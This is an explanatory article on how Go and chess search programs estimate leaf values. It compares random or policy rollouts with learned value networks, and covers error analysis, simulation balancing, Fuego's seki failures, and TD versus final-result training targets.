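# Rollouts and learned evaluation functions in AlphaGo-style search

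## What must a game-playing search estimate when it stops looking ahead?

Programs that play board games such as chess and Go choose their moves by search. They generate positions that could follow from the current one, evaluate each one, and play the move that leads to the best. In all but the smallest games, the search has to stop long before the game would end. The program must then estimate who is winning at each position where the search stops, called a leaf position.

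Two methods of getting that estimate dominate the literature. A rollout plays a quick game from the leaf position to the end, using a fast and usually weak rule to pick moves for both sides, and takes the result as the estimate. A learned evaluator is a function, trained beforehand on many positions, that turns the leaf position directly into a number. Google DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo, which beat the European champion Fan Hui in 2015 and the leading professional Lee Sedol in 2016, used both. Its 2017 successor, AlphaGo Zero, used only the learned evaluator.

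### The game tree

In chess and Go, both players see the whole position, chance plays no part, and one side's win is the other side's loss. All the ways a game could continue form a tree. The present position is the root, each legal move is a branch to a new position, and each path ends when the game is over. If every position offers $b$ legal moves and every game lasts $d$ moves, the tree contains $b^d$ games.

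The number of legal moves per position, $b$, is about 35 in chess and 250 in Go, and the game length in moves, $d$, is about 80 and 150, according to Silver, Huang and colleagues in *Mastering the Game of Go with Deep Neural Networks and Tree Search*, the 2016 paper on AlphaGo. That makes roughly $10^{123}$ games of chess and $10^{360}$ of Go. These figures are loose. Plaat (2020), in *Learning to Play*, puts Go nearer to 200 legal moves and 250 moves a game, which adds about two hundred zeros to the total. By any of these estimates, searching every game is infeasible. In *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess* (1950), one of the first papers on the subject, Shannon estimated that chess has $10^{120}$ lines of play and calculated that a machine checking one every microsecond would need more than $10^{90}$ years to choose its first move.

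Alpha-beta pruning lets a search skip a branch once it has established that a sensible opponent would never allow it. But Plaat shows that even a perfect version must examine about the square root of the number of leaves. For a tree with a million leaves, that is about a thousand, but for one with $10^{360}$ leaves, it is still about $10^{180}$.

### Optimal value and policy value

Count a win as +1 and a loss as −1 (and a draw, where the game has draws, as 0). Every position $s$ then has an optimal value $v^*(s)$, the outcome if both sides play perfectly from there. A short recursion defines it:

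$$v^*(s) = \begin{cases} z & \text{if the game is over at } s \\ \max_a \left[-v^*(f(s,a))\right] & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Here $z$ is the final result and $f(s,a)$ is the position after move $a$. The value is from the viewpoint of the player whose turn it is, so its sign flips with each move. A position is won if at least one move leads to a position that is lost for the opponent. This is called the minimax rule because one side maximises the value that the other minimises.

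There is also a humbler quantity. A policy $p$ is any rule that gives each legal move a probability. The policy value is the average outcome if both players choose all their remaining moves by that rule:

$$v^p(s) = \mathbb{E}\left[z \mid \text{start at } s,\ \text{all moves drawn from } p\right]$$

A position's optimal value $v^*$ can be far from its value $v^p$ under a policy $p$. Suppose a position has ten legal moves, one of which wins immediately while the other nine lose immediately. Its optimal value is +1, but if $p$ picks moves at random, its policy value is $0.1 \times 1 + 0.9 \times (-1) = -0.8$. A program would ideally use $v^*$, but it cannot compute it. It can estimate $v^p$ by playing some games with $p$. Much of the disagreement over how to evaluate a leaf position is about how well $v^p$ approximates $v^*$, and for which $p$.

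### Cutting the tree short

Depth-limited search cuts the tree at a chosen depth, assigns each leaf position an approximate value $v(s) \approx v^*(s)$, and runs the minimax recursion on what is left. Shannon described this for chess with a hand-written formula. It adds up the pieces (9 for a queen, 5 for a rook, 3 for a bishop or knight, 1 for a pawn), subtracts half a point for each weak pawn, and adds a tenth of a point for each legal move. The king counts 200, so losing it outweighs everything else. The formula therefore measures positions in pawns rather than in wins and losses.

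In Shannon's example, White has three moves and Black has three replies to each, which gives nine leaf positions. Black's best replies hold White to +1, −7 and −6, so White plays the move worth +1. The procedure doesn't check whether the nine leaf scores are accurate. Shannon warned that the formula for these scores makes sense only in quiet positions, because halfway through an exchange of queens, one side is a queen ahead for just one move.

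IBM's Deep Blue relied on hand-written evaluation when it beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. The same approach failed in Go. The stones are all alike, so a program can't add up the values of different pieces as Shannon proposed for chess, and a move may show its effect only a hundred moves later. Researchers spent years on Go formulas and never found one that was both fast and reliable.

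### Two ways to fill the gap

A rollout evaluates a leaf position without a formula. A rollout policy chooses moves for both sides until the game ends, and the rules determine the winner. This suits Go because a finished board is easy to score, even when the position a hundred moves earlier was hard to judge. Each rollout returns only +1 or −1, but the average of many approaches $v^p$ for the rollout policy $p$. The estimate therefore has variance, the random scatter that averaging more rollouts reduces. It also has bias, the gap between $v^p$ and $v^*$, which more rollouts do not reduce.

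A learned evaluator, like Shannon's evaluation function, maps positions to numbers, but the mapping comes from training instead of a chess player's rules of thumb. The programmer supplies many positions, each with a target such as the result of the game it came from, and an algorithm adjusts the function's internal weights until its outputs fit the targets. When the function is a neural network, it is usually called a value network. During search, one pass through the network gives a number between −1 and +1; an output of +0.3 corresponds to a 65% chance of winning. A second pass over the same input gives the same number, so averaging repeated passes can't reduce the error left after training. AlphaGo's value network was also trained to estimate the value of a position under a particular policy, rather than $v^*$. That policy was a strong neural network, far better than any policy that could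 play out whole games quickly.

Rollouts and learned evaluation functions are both older than AlphaGo. In the early 1990s Gerald Tesauro's TD-Gammon reached master level at backgammon with a neural network trained on games against itself, and in 1996 Tesauro and Gregory Galperin used rollouts for the same game. Random play-outs developed separately. Plaat traces them from Bruce Abramson's experiments with Othello in 1990 to the physicist Bernd Brügmann's 1993 program for Go on a small 9×9 board. Brügmann's program had no heuristic knowledge of good play. It played random games to the end after each candidate move and averaged the results. It beat random play but not the hand-built programs of the day, and most of the field treated it as a curiosity until Bruno Bouzy and Bernard Helmstetter revived the idea in 2003.

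In 2006, Rémi Coulom combined play-outs with a growing search tree and named the result Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS). Within a few years, Go programs improved from about 10 kyu, a middling amateur rank, to 2 or 3 dan, a strong amateur rank.

### Monte Carlo tree search, step by step

MCTS grows its tree gradually through repeated simulations instead of searching to a fixed depth. Each simulation goes from the root down to a leaf position and back up, and most simulations follow the moves that look best so far. For every move $a$ from every position $s$ in the tree, AlphaGo-style programs keep a visit count $N$, an average value $Q$ and a prior probability $P$. The prior comes from a policy network, a neural network that gives each legal move a probability. The search uses these probabilities to decide which moves to try first.

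A simulation begins with selection. At each position the search takes the move with the highest $Q + u$, where

$$u(s,a) = c\,P(s,a)\,\frac{\sqrt{\sum_b N(s,b)}}{1 + N(s,a)}$$

The sum runs over all moves from $s$, and the constant $c$ sets how adventurous the search is. The bonus $u$ is large for moves that the policy network likes and the search has rarely tried, and it fades as their visits accumulate. Suppose Black is to move at the root with three legal moves, $c = 1$, and nine simulations already done, so that the square root is 3:

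| Move | Prior $P$ | Visits $N$ | Average $Q$ | Bonus $u$ | $Q + u$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.4 | 5 | +0.2 | 0.2 | **0.4** |
| B | 0.5 | 2 | 0 | 0.5 | **0.5** |
| C | 0.1 | 2 | 0 | 0.1 | **0.1** |

The tenth simulation goes to B, although A has the better average, because B has a high prior and only two visits. C has the same record as B but is not chosen because its prior is lower. The search then applies the same rule to the position after B, now from White's side, and continues until it reaches a position that is not yet in the tree.

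Expansion adds that leaf position to the tree with empty statistics and stores the policy network's prior for each legal move there. AlphaGo added a position only after the move leading to it had gathered enough visits, while AlphaGo Zero added every new leaf position immediately.

The program then evaluates the leaf position. It can either play one game from there to the end (a rollout) and get +1 or −1, or run a learned evaluation network once and get, say, +0.3 for Black.

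Backup then carries the leaf estimate up the path. Every move on the path gains one visit, and its $Q$ becomes the average of all the leaf estimates below it (with the sign reversed for White's moves). B now has three visits. A rollout changes B's average from 0 to +0.33 if Black won or −0.33 if Black lost, while the network's estimate of +0.3 changes it to +0.10.

The choice of method affects which move the search selects next. After ten simulations, A has a score of 0.41. If a rollout from B is won, B scores 0.73 and the search selects it again. If the rollout is lost, B scores only 0.06 and the search selects A. With the network's estimate, B scores 0.50, slightly ahead of A. A single rollout early in a search can therefore decide which move is explored next, though later results dilute its influence.

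When time runs out, AlphaGo plays the move with the most visits, a choice less sensitive to a few outlier results than picking the highest average. MCTS takes averages even though $v^*$ is defined with a maximum. As simulations accumulate, the selection rule sends an ever larger share of them to the best moves, so the averages approach the values of those moves. Levente Kocsis and Csaba Szepesvári proved in 2006 that the values converge to $v^*$ under a selection rule called UCT, which has no prior. *Multi-primitive in-memory computing for Monte Carlo tree search* (2026) gives the UCT score for a move with $w$ wins in $n$ visits as $w/n + C\sqrt{\ln N / n}$, where $N$ is the parent's visit count. Real searches stop well before the values converge, so the quality of the leaf estimates still matters.

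Only the evaluation step changes when a program replaces rollouts with a learned evaluator. *TreeIRL* (2025), which applies MCTS to city driving, has the same four steps whether the third uses a value function or a rollout. DeepMind's programs also follow this pattern, with some simplifications. In *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues describe AlphaGo Zero's selection phase as almost identical to the original AlphaGo's.

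### Two terms to read with care

The word "rollout" has changed meaning. Older papers use "playout", "rollout" and "simulation" for the quick game played from a leaf position to the end. AlphaGo Zero ran 1,600 simulations for each move in its training games and never played a game out from the leaf. *ELF OpenGo* (Tian, Ma and colleagues, 2019), which describes an open reimplementation by Facebook's AI researchers of DeepMind's later program AlphaZero, also uses 1,600 simulations per move that each end in a network evaluation, but calls them "rollouts". So when Tian and colleagues report that doubling the rollouts makes their finished program about 200 Elo stronger, the gain comes from a larger search tree, not from playing games out.

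Elo is the usual scale of playing strength, named after Arpad Elo, who devised it for chess. Only differences matter. A player rated $\Delta$ points above the opponent has an expected score of

$$\frac{1}{1 + 10^{-\Delta/400}}$$

with a win counting 1 and a draw one half. A lead of 200 points thus means winning about 75% of games, and a lead of 400 about 91%. (The formula printed in the AlphaGo Zero paper has the exponential function in place of the power of ten. Taken literally, it would give 62% for 200 points, which contradicts the 75% stated in the same paper.)

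A program's rating also depends on its opponents. If the rating is based on games against the program's own earlier versions, it rises whenever the newest version beats the previous one, even if an older version would have beaten both. Tian and colleagues found that comparing versions at shorter intervals inflated the ratings further. An Elo gain from self-play is therefore weaker evidence of improvement than the same gain against outside opponents.

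## How wrong can a rollout be, and why?

The average of a set of rollouts has both bias and variance, and a short formula gives the size of each.

### The error of an average

Suppose a program plays $n$ independent rollouts from a leaf position and takes their average result, $\bar z$, as its estimate. Each result $z$ is +1 or −1 and has mean $v^p$. Since $z^2$ is always 1, a single result has variance $1-(v^p)^2$, and the average of $n$ results has that variance divided by $n$. The estimate misses the optimal value by

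$$\bar z - v^* = (\bar z - v^p) + (v^p - v^*)$$

Squaring this and taking the expectation leaves no cross term, because $\bar z - v^p$ is zero on average. The mean squared error is therefore

$$\mathbb{E}\left[(\bar z - v^*)^2\right] = (v^p - v^*)^2 + \frac{1-(v^p)^2}{n}$$

The term $(v^p - v^*)^2$ is the squared bias, which comes from weak play. The fraction is sampling noise, the only part that shrinks as $n$ grows.

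At a leaf with $v^p = 0.2$, the side in question wins 60% of rollouts. A single rollout has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{0.96} \approx 0.98$, almost as large as the result of ±1. Averaging 100 rollouts reduces the standard deviation to 0.098, and reducing it by another factor of ten takes 10,000 rollouts in total.

Small differences between moves therefore take many rollouts to detect. Suppose two moves have policy values near 0.2 that differ by 0.02, or one percentage point in winning rate. With $n$ rollouts for each move, the difference between their averages has a standard error of $\sqrt{2 \times 0.96/n}$. Reducing that error to 0.01, so that the gap equals two standard errors, takes about 19,200 rollouts for each move.

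Bias is usually the bigger problem. The usual half-point in Go scoring rules out draws, so $v^*$ is always +1 or −1, and an estimate of 0.2 is off by either 0.8 or 1.2. Rollout estimates are biased even in positions that rollouts get mostly right. If Black has a forced win and wins 92.5% of the rollouts, then $v^p = 0.85$ and the bias is 0.15. From the thirteenth rollout on, this bias contributes more to the squared error than the noise does. After 10,000 rollouts, the noise is down to about 0.005, but the bias is still 0.15.

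### How a wrong value can give the right move

Rollouts with errors of this size can still be useful because the program only needs to choose a move, and for that the values only have to be in the right order. If the policy undervalues every move by 0.3, the error cancels when the program compares moves.

The errors don't have to be equal for the rollouts to rank the moves correctly. Suppose a winning move has a policy value of +0.3 and a losing move has −0.1. The estimates are off by 0.7 and 0.9, yet the winning move still comes out ahead. If the losing move has a policy value of +0.35 instead, bias has reversed the order, and more rollouts make the program more likely to choose the wrong move. With 100 rollouts for each move, a program that picks the higher average chooses the losing move about 65% of the time. With 10,000, it does so practically always.

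When does weak play keep the order intact? James, Konidaris and Rosman (2017), in *An Analysis of Monte Carlo Tree Search*, studied this for completely random rollouts. In their simplest example, a walker stands on a line of squares numbered 0 to $N$, steps left or right, and pays 1 for every step until reaching square $N$. (A step left from square 0 leaves the walker in place.) The optimal value of square $s$ is $s - N$, while random steps give

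$$v^p(s) = (N + s + 1)(s - N)$$

With $N = 10$, the optimal values of squares 0, 5 and 9 are −10, −5 and −1, and the random values are −110, −80 and −20. The random values are wrong by a factor of ten or more, but they rise with every step to the right, so a walker who compares neighbouring squares always goes the right way. (James and colleagues call the random value a positive affine transformation of the optimal one, meaning a rescaling plus a shift. It is actually quadratic in $s$, but it increases with $s$, and that is enough.)

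They also derive a general condition, based on how smoothly value varies between positions. Let $M$ be the largest change in optimal value per unit of distance between positions, and $d_{max}$ the largest distance between any two. Suppose move $a$ is better than move $b$ by $\varepsilon$, and the game can end in $N$ final positions. Random play after $a$ then averages over endings that are each at most $M d_{max}$ worse than the best one. It keeps $a$ ahead of $b$ if

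$$M < \frac{N\varepsilon}{d_{max}(N-1)}$$

When $N$ is large, this condition roughly requires the whole spread of outcomes to be smaller than the gap between the two moves. Few interesting games come close to meeting it. In Go, moving one stone can turn a won ending into a lost one. The derivation also relies on random play doing no better than optimal play after the bad move $b$. That holds for a single agent, the only case the paper covers. In a two-player rollout, the opponent plays randomly too, so a bad move can look better than it is because the opponent fails to punish it.

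The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so rollouts can work even when it isn't met. James and colleagues tested what happens as smoothness declines by varying how abruptly the effect of a move could change between neighbouring squares on a 10×10 grid. They evaluated each square by random play and chose the move that looked best. As the changes became more abrupt, they chose an optimal move on fewer squares.

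### A better player can give worse rollouts

Making the rollout policy play better can reduce bias, and perfect play would eliminate it because $v^p$ would equal $v^*$. But a smaller improvement can weaken the search, as Gelly and Silver (2007) found on the small 9×9 Go board in *Combining Online and Offline Knowledge in UCT*.

They started from MoGo, then the strongest 9×9 program, whose rollouts used hand-written rules. In place of those rules, they tried an evaluation function that another program, RLGO, had learned from self-play. The function adds up learned weights for small patterns of stones, up to 3×3 points, and converts the sum into a probability of winning. A policy that always picked the move with the highest probability would have no variety, so they added randomness in one of three ways: an occasional random move, noise in the evaluations, or move probabilities that rise with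 the evaluation.

The learned policies were far better players than MoGo's rules. Each pair of policies played 6,000 games, and the learned policies with little randomness won over 90% of theirs against both random play and MoGo's rules. Gelly and Silver then used each policy for rollouts, playing 1,000 games from each of 200 positions that they had labelled by hand with the correct value. None of the learned policies came close to the accuracy of MoGo's rules. An odd choice of test positions doesn't explain this result, because the learned policies were still the stronger players when the matches were repeated from those positions.

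The results were similar in the full search. At 5,000 simulations per move, the search won 48.6% of games against GnuGo, a conventional program with hand-written knowledge, when it used MoGo's rules for rollouts, and 8.9% when it used random rollouts. With the best learned policy it won 9.4%, with a standard error of 1.9 points, so the learned policy was not measurably better than random moves. Every version ran the same number of simulations in these matches, but the learned policies played only 150 rollouts a second, against 4,300 for MoGo's rules, so they would have done worse still under a time limit.

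The learned function was sound, but it was of little use for choosing every move of a rollout. It was more useful inside the tree, where Gelly and Silver applied it once to each newly added move to give it a starting value instead of an empty record. This raised the win rate of an improved version of MoGo's search from 60% to 69% against GnuGo at a harder setting.

Their explanation is that each policy steers its rollouts towards particular kinds of games. If those games favour one side more than good play would, the average is wrong however sensible the individual moves look. In the extreme case of a policy with no randomness, every rollout from a given leaf is the same game, so the estimate has no noise and is either exactly right or off by 2.

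James and colleagues showed in artificial game trees that knowledge in rollouts can help a lot, but that a policy strongly biased toward a wrong move does worse than a random one. Every position had five moves, and the same move was always best. They drew the rollout moves from a bell curve centred on one of the moves and allowed only 30 simulations per decision. Over 10,000 trees, a narrow curve centred on the best move gave the best results, and a narrow curve centred on a wrong move gave the worst, below uniformly random rollouts. A very wide curve performed about the same as random rollouts. In a deeper tree, a policy that chose the best move 60% of the time and each of the others 10% of the time beat random rollouts at every number of simulations. These trees exaggerate the effect of bias somewhat, because a policy that favours a wrong move repeats the same mistake at every step.

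### Balancing mistakes instead of removing them

If skewed games are the problem, a rollout policy might be allowed plenty of mistakes as long as both sides make them equally. Silver and Tesauro (2009), in *Monte-Carlo Simulation Balancing*, turned this idea into a training method. (Tesauro had earlier written TD-Gammon, and Silver later led the work on AlphaGo.)

Measure all values from Black's side, and let $\delta_t = v^*(s_{t+1}) - v^*(s_t)$ be the change in optimal value caused by the move at time $t$. Perfect moves have $\delta_t = 0$. Silver and Tesauro call a policy strong if the average of $\delta_t^2$ is small, and balanced if the errors add up to roughly zero on average. Over a complete rollout the sum of the $\delta_t$ telescopes to $z - v^*(s)$, the final result minus the optimal value at the start. The full imbalance of a policy is therefore

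$$B_\infty = \mathbb{E}_s\left[\left(\mathbb{E}\left[\textstyle\sum_t \delta_t \mid s\right]\right)^2\right] = \mathbb{E}_s\left[(v^p(s) - v^*(s))^2\right]$$

This is the squared bias from the error formula, averaged over positions. Training for strength reduces it only indirectly.

They illustrate the difference with an invented game of 100 moves, scored in points, from a starting position worth 0. One pair of players is strong but unequal, losing on average 0.1 and 0.2 points per move. The other pair is weak, and both players lose 0.5 on average. If the players alternate, the strong pair drifts by $50 \times 0.1 = 5$ points on average. The weak pair doesn't drift, but its errors are so large that a single game typically ends about 5 points from 0. A single game is therefore about equally unreliable with either pair. After 30 games, however, the weak pair's average has a standard error of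 only 0.9 points, while the strong pair's average is still 5 points off.

The training method needs positions with known values. Silver and Tesauro took positions from 1,000 random games on tiny 5×5 and 6×6 boards, and estimated their optimal values with deep searches by Fuego, an open-source Go program. Their policy had 107 adjustable weights for patterns of up to 2×2 points. For each position, the algorithm plays one batch of rollouts to measure the bias, then a separate batch to estimate which change in the weights would make Black win more often. The update multiplies the two:

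$$\Delta\theta = \alpha\,\left(\hat v^*(s) - \bar z\right)\,\hat g(s)$$

Here $\theta$ is the weights, $\alpha$ the step size, $\hat v^*(s)$ Fuego's estimate and $\hat g(s)$ the direction that raises Black's average result. The patterns typical of Black's wins gain weight if Black wins too few rollouts and lose weight if Black wins too many. The batches have to be separate because errors shared by both factors would distort their product. Two-step balancing, a variant that needs less computation, only requires errors to cancel over a move and its reply. It works through all such pairs without playing any rollouts.

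For comparison, they trained the same kind of policy to imitate Fuego's moves (apprenticeship learning) and to win games against itself (reinforcement learning). Each policy then entered a tournament twice. Once it chose its moves directly. The other time, it supplied the rollouts for a very simple search, which played 100 games after every legal move and chose the move with the most wins. The ratings are in Elo, with direct random play set to 0:

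| Rollout policy | 5×5 direct | 5×5 search | 6×6 direct | 6×6 search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0 | 1031 | 0 | 970 |
| Apprenticeship learning | 671 | 1107 | 569 | 1047 |
| Reinforcement learning, 100,000 games | 947 | 1159 | 850 | 1023 |
| Full balancing | 719 | 1367 | 658 | 1301 |
| Two-step balancing | 720 | 1357 | 444 | 1109 |

On both boards, reinforcement learning produced the best direct player by about 200 points, but full balancing beat it by more than 200 points when used in the search. As the reinforcement learner got better at playing, its evaluation error fell at first, then began to rise after about 20,000 training games. On both boards, the search did better with an early version of the policy than with the final one. Silver and Tesauro attribute this to a growing lack of variety in the policy's moves.

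The paper also describes the balanced search as comparable to GnuGo, which is true on the 5×5 board, where GnuGo scored 1376. But on the 6×6 board, GnuGo scored 1534, more than 200 points higher than the balanced search.

Those experiments used small boards and a simple search, so they didn't show whether balancing would help a serious program. In *Monte-Carlo Simulation Balancing in Practice*, Huang, Coulom and Lin tested it in Erica, a leading Go program written by Shih-Chieh Huang, who later became the second author of the AlphaGo paper. Erica generated its own training targets by evaluating 5,000 positions from its 9×9 games with 100,000 rollouts each. It won 69% of games against Fuego with its earlier rollout policy, which was fitted to the moves of strong human players, and 78% with the balanced policy, a gain of about 80 Elo.

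The balanced policy also played strangely. One pattern ranked 1,847th when the policy was trained to imitate human moves, but 11th after balancing. The new policy also made captures and escapes much more predictably. Huang and colleagues suggest that strong players often have subtle alternatives to an obvious capture, but a rollout policy can't follow up on them. An ugly move may be useful in a rollout if it gets the other side to answer correctly, so that a group lives or dies as it should. They admit that these interpretations are speculative.

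The gains were also narrower than the headline result suggests. Against GNU Go, the balanced policy won 62.6% of games and the imitation policy 59.3%, a difference within the margin of error. On the 19×19 board, the patterns learned on 9×9 won 33%, compared with 42% for imitation. *Monte-Carlo simulation balancing revisited* (2016) describes the method as successful on 9×9 but so far unsuccessful on boards as large as 19×19, where imitating experts remained the usual choice. Lower error didn't always mean better play either, since Erica's error on the training positions kept falling after its winning rate had levelled off.

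### Counting blunders in Fuego

A simple test of a rollout policy's balance is how often its rollouts contain an even number of blunders, which are moves that turn a won position into a lost one. One blunder reverses the result and a second restores it, so a rollout with an even number of blunders ends with the right winner. Fernando and Müller, in *Analyzing Simulations in Monte Carlo Tree Search for the Game of Go*, checked whether policies with more of these rollouts make the search stronger.

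Fuego's rollout policy is a list of rules, and it chooses from the moves proposed by the first rule that proposes any. Fernando and Müller removed one rule at a time, had each reduced policy play itself 100 times on a 9×9 board, and used Fuego's full search to find the blunders. They also ran 2,000 games between the search with each reduced policy and the search with the complete one. Finally, they used about 57,000 positions from games on a server for Go programs to estimate how many points each policy's moves lose on average.

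| Rule removed | Games with an even number of blunders | Points lost per move | Wins against the complete version |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72% | 4.52 | 49.5% |
| Rescue stones about to be captured | 85% | 4.81 | 18.2% |
| All pattern rules | 65% | 5.57 | 25.9% |
| Learned pattern weights only | 77% | 4.73 | 46.4% |

The blunder count did not predict how well a policy would work in the search. The policy without the rescue rule had more games with an even number of blunders than any other version, yet it severely weakened the search.

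Fernando and Müller give two reasons. Their test games began from an empty board, so they reached different positions from those at the bottom of a search tree. More importantly, the policies often produced long runs of blunders. In one example, a single point decides whether a white group lives or dies. Both players should play there, Black to kill the group and White to save it, but no rule in the policy proposes the point. Both sides keep playing elsewhere, and each of these moves counts as a blunder. Whether the total number of blunders is even or odd depends on how many other moves are available.

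The average number of points lost tracked the strength of the search, especially in a second set of policies that added single rules to random play, but it is a rough guide at best. Removing the rescue rule increases the average loss by only 0.08 points per move more than removing the learned pattern weights does, yet the search wins 18% of games without the rescue rule and 46% without the pattern weights. Also, the points lost were measured with Fuego's own search and its usual rollouts, so any misjudgement built into those rollouts would go unnoticed.

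*On Semeai Detection in Monte-Carlo Go*, by Graf, Schaefers and Platzner, helps explain the collapse without the rescue rule. It points out that a policy with a rule for attacking also needs a matching rule for defending. The reduced version of Fuego still had its capturing rules but could rescue its own stones only by luck or through some other rule. That probably skewed fights towards the attacker, a bias that counting blunders over whole games couldn't reveal.

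### Capturing races, mutual life and safe groups

Rollouts repeatedly make the same errors in some Go positions. A group of stones dies when the opponent occupies every empty point next to it. It is permanently safe if it encloses two separate empty points, called eyes, because the opponent can't fill both at once. Two neighbouring opposing groups that both lack two eyes may end up in a capturing race (*semeai* in Japanese), won by whichever side surrounds the other first. Or both may survive in mutual life (*seki*), where neither side plays on the shared empty points because doing so would lose its own stones.

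Strong players treat such a fight as settled once they have worked out the correct replies, but a rollout policy has to play those replies in every rollout. If a race needs five exact replies and the policy plays each one correctly 80% of the time, it completes the whole sequence in only 33% of rollouts. Seki is hard because the right play is to leave the position alone, while a rollout keeps choosing moves until the board is nearly full.

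Rollout error gets worse when a position has several fights at once. Suppose White must keep two groups alive to win, and can do so with correct play. If each group survives in 70% of rollouts, independently of the other, both survive in only 49%, so a position that White has already won looks slightly better for Black.

Shih-Chieh Huang and Martin Müller built a set of 9×9 positions to expose these weaknesses for a 2013 paper on the limits of MCTS in Go. Twenty of them contain seki, and fifteen contain two safe groups that rollouts tend to kill. Graf and colleagues ran their program Gomorra on five of the two-safe-groups positions, and it favoured Black in all five. A later analysis found that Black does win one of them, so Gomorra was wrong about four. In one of those four, White can win two capturing races. After 128,000 simulations, the final scores formed four clusters, each matching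 a different outcome of the two races, and only one cluster contained the correct result. Noise can't explain the error, because the average of 128,000 independent rollouts would have a standard error below 0.003. The average was wrong because it mixed the correct outcome with several that good play rules out.

Fuego lost games to people because of similar errors. Müller (2010), in *Fuego-GB Prototype at the Human machine competition in Barcelona 2010*, analysed a 13×13 game that the program lost to the strong amateur Shang-Rong Tsai. At one point Fuego, playing Black, had about 18 points and White had about 26.5, with nothing left to contest. After more than three million simulations, Fuego still estimated its chance of winning at 60%.

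Müller then looked at who owned each point of the board at the end of the rollouts. White had won a capturing race in the top left, but the rollouts gave White only a slight edge there. In the bottom left, Black captured a completely safe white group in more than half of the rollouts. As the number of simulations rose from 10,000 to 10 million, the estimate for the race seemed to improve, but the estimate for the safe group did not. The search tree rarely grew deep enough to settle these fights, so the rollout policy determined their outcome.

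He also followed one rollout move by move. An early capture happened to weaken the safe white group, and a random exchange then left it in danger. White could have saved it, but none of Fuego's rules generated the saving moves, so White could only have played them by chance. A second white group died after White failed to answer a threat and later filled in its own eye space. The rollout handled several similar fights correctly, but the loss of these two groups was enough to give Black the game.

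In a 9×9 game against the professional Ping-Chiang Chou in the same competition, White's stones lived in seki and Fuego's position was hopeless. Fuego still estimated its chances at near 50%, and the estimate even rose after the seki formed, so Müller had to resign for it. Long before the game, he had written a fix that greatly improved Fuego's play in seki, but he had left it out because it made the program slightly weaker overall.

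## How is a learned evaluation function trained, and what errors does it make?

Programmers usually train a learned evaluator on games that some policy played out beforehand, though the evaluator doesn't play games out during the search. They have to choose that policy and the number the evaluator should learn to output for each position. The two standard choices for this number are the final result of the game and the evaluator's own estimate from later in the same game.

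### Two training targets

Measure all values from Black's side, so that the sign doesn't flip with each move, and let $v_\theta(s)$ be the output of an evaluator with weights $\theta$. Regression on final results takes a position $s_t$ from a finished game with result $z$ and changes the weights by

$$\Delta\theta = \alpha\,\big(z - v_\theta(s_t)\big)\,\frac{\partial v_\theta(s_t)}{\partial\theta}$$

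Here $\alpha$ is the step size, and the derivative gives the direction that raises the output. For an output of +0.3, the update raises it if Black won and lowers it if Black lost, with a step almost twice as large after a loss.

Over many games these corrections balance at the average result. If policy $p$ played the rest of the game, the expected squared error of an output $v$ is

$$\mathbb{E}\left[(z - v)^2\right] = \big(v - v^p(s)\big)^2 + 1 - \big(v^p(s)\big)^2$$

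which is smallest at $v = v^p(s)$. The final result is therefore an unbiased target for the policy value. The rest of the formula is the variance of a single result, which no evaluator can remove, so errors measured against game results stay well above zero however good the evaluator is.

Temporal-difference (TD) learning, which Richard Sutton introduced in 1988, doesn't wait for the result. It uses the evaluator's output after the next move as the target for the position before it:

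$$\Delta\theta = \alpha\,\big(v_\theta(s_{t+1}) - v_\theta(s_t)\big)\,\frac{\partial v_\theta(s_t)}{\partial\theta}$$

The real result $z$ replaces $v_\theta(s_{t+1})$ only when the next move ends the game, so information about who won enters there and spreads back to earlier positions over many updates.

The one-step target is much less noisy than the final result. *On the Variance of Temporal Difference Learning and its Reduction* (2026) shows that the variance of a final result is the sum of the variances from successive stretches of play. The one-step target includes only the first move's share. Suppose $v^p = 0.2$ and the policy is equally likely to move to a position worth 0.3 or one worth 0.1. If the evaluation function is correct for both positions, the one-step target has a variance of 0.01, compared with 0.96 for the final result.

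The TD target is biased when the evaluator misjudges later positions. If it overrates both of those later positions by 0.2, the target averages 0.4 instead of 0.2, and replaying the same move a million times doesn't help until the later estimates improve. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) also says that the bias shrinks as the estimates improve, while the variance is low from the start. In Sutton's demonstration on a five-state random walk, TD learned faster than regression on final results and needed less data.

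TD also pools data from different games. Suppose ten openings all lead to the same middle-game position, and a program has 100 games of each. Regression estimates each opening's value from that opening's 100 results, while TD estimates all ten from the value of the shared position, which is itself estimated from 1,000 results. *Adaptive Temporal-Difference Learning for Policy Evaluation with Per-State Uncertainty Estimates* (2019) gives a similar example with $k$ starting states, where TD cuts the variance by a factor of $k$. *On the Statistical Benefits of Temporal Difference Learning* (2023) proves that, in the setting it analyses, training on final results never gives more accurate value estimates than TD.

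That guarantee doesn't hold for a neural network, which can't store a separate value for every position. If this limitation causes an error at the shared position, TD passes the error on to all ten openings, which *Adaptive Temporal-Difference Learning* calls leakage. In the paper's example, TD still does better when data are scarce, but with enough data the noise in the final results averages out and the leaked bias can become the larger problem.

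### Mixing the targets

A program can also use a weighted average of all the later evaluations and the final result. For a game that ends at time $T$, the target for position $s_t$ is

$$G_t^\lambda = (1-\lambda)\sum_{n=1}^{T-t-1}\lambda^{n-1}\,v_\theta(s_{t+n}) + \lambda^{T-t-1}\,z$$

Setting $\lambda = 0$ gives the one-step target and $\lambda = 1$ gives the final result. (AlphaGo's mixing parameter, which weights rollouts against the value network during search, is also written $\lambda$ but is unrelated.) Tesauro trained the early versions of TD-Gammon with a mixed target. Small values of $\lambda$ worked about equally well, so he later set $\lambda$ to 0, which halved the computation. TD-Gammon 2.1 learned from 1.5 million games against itself.

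DeepMind's Go programs trained on final game results instead, and most of their successors did the same. *Revisiting Regularized Policy Optimization for Stable and Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (Ota, Osa and colleagues, 2026) tested this choice on 9×9 Go, using an already trained network to measure the squared bias and variance of the targets. As λ rose, the bias fell and the variance grew, and their sum was smallest at a λ between 0 and 1.

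They then trained a program called KLENT, which learns from self-play without any tree search, on five board games with $\lambda = e^{-1/8} \approx 0.88$. That setting gives the final result less than 1% of the weight when 40 moves are left in a game and 42% when eight are left. Replacing the mixed target with either extreme made the program weaker, especially in 9×9 Go and Hex, a game about connecting opposite sides of the board. The exact value of λ mattered little within the range they tried. KLENT also needed a quarter as many simulator calls as the best AlphaZero-style competitor to reach an average win rate of 50% against fixed opponents, but this is weaker evidence for the mixed target than the comparison between settings of λ, because the two programs differ in much more than their value targets.

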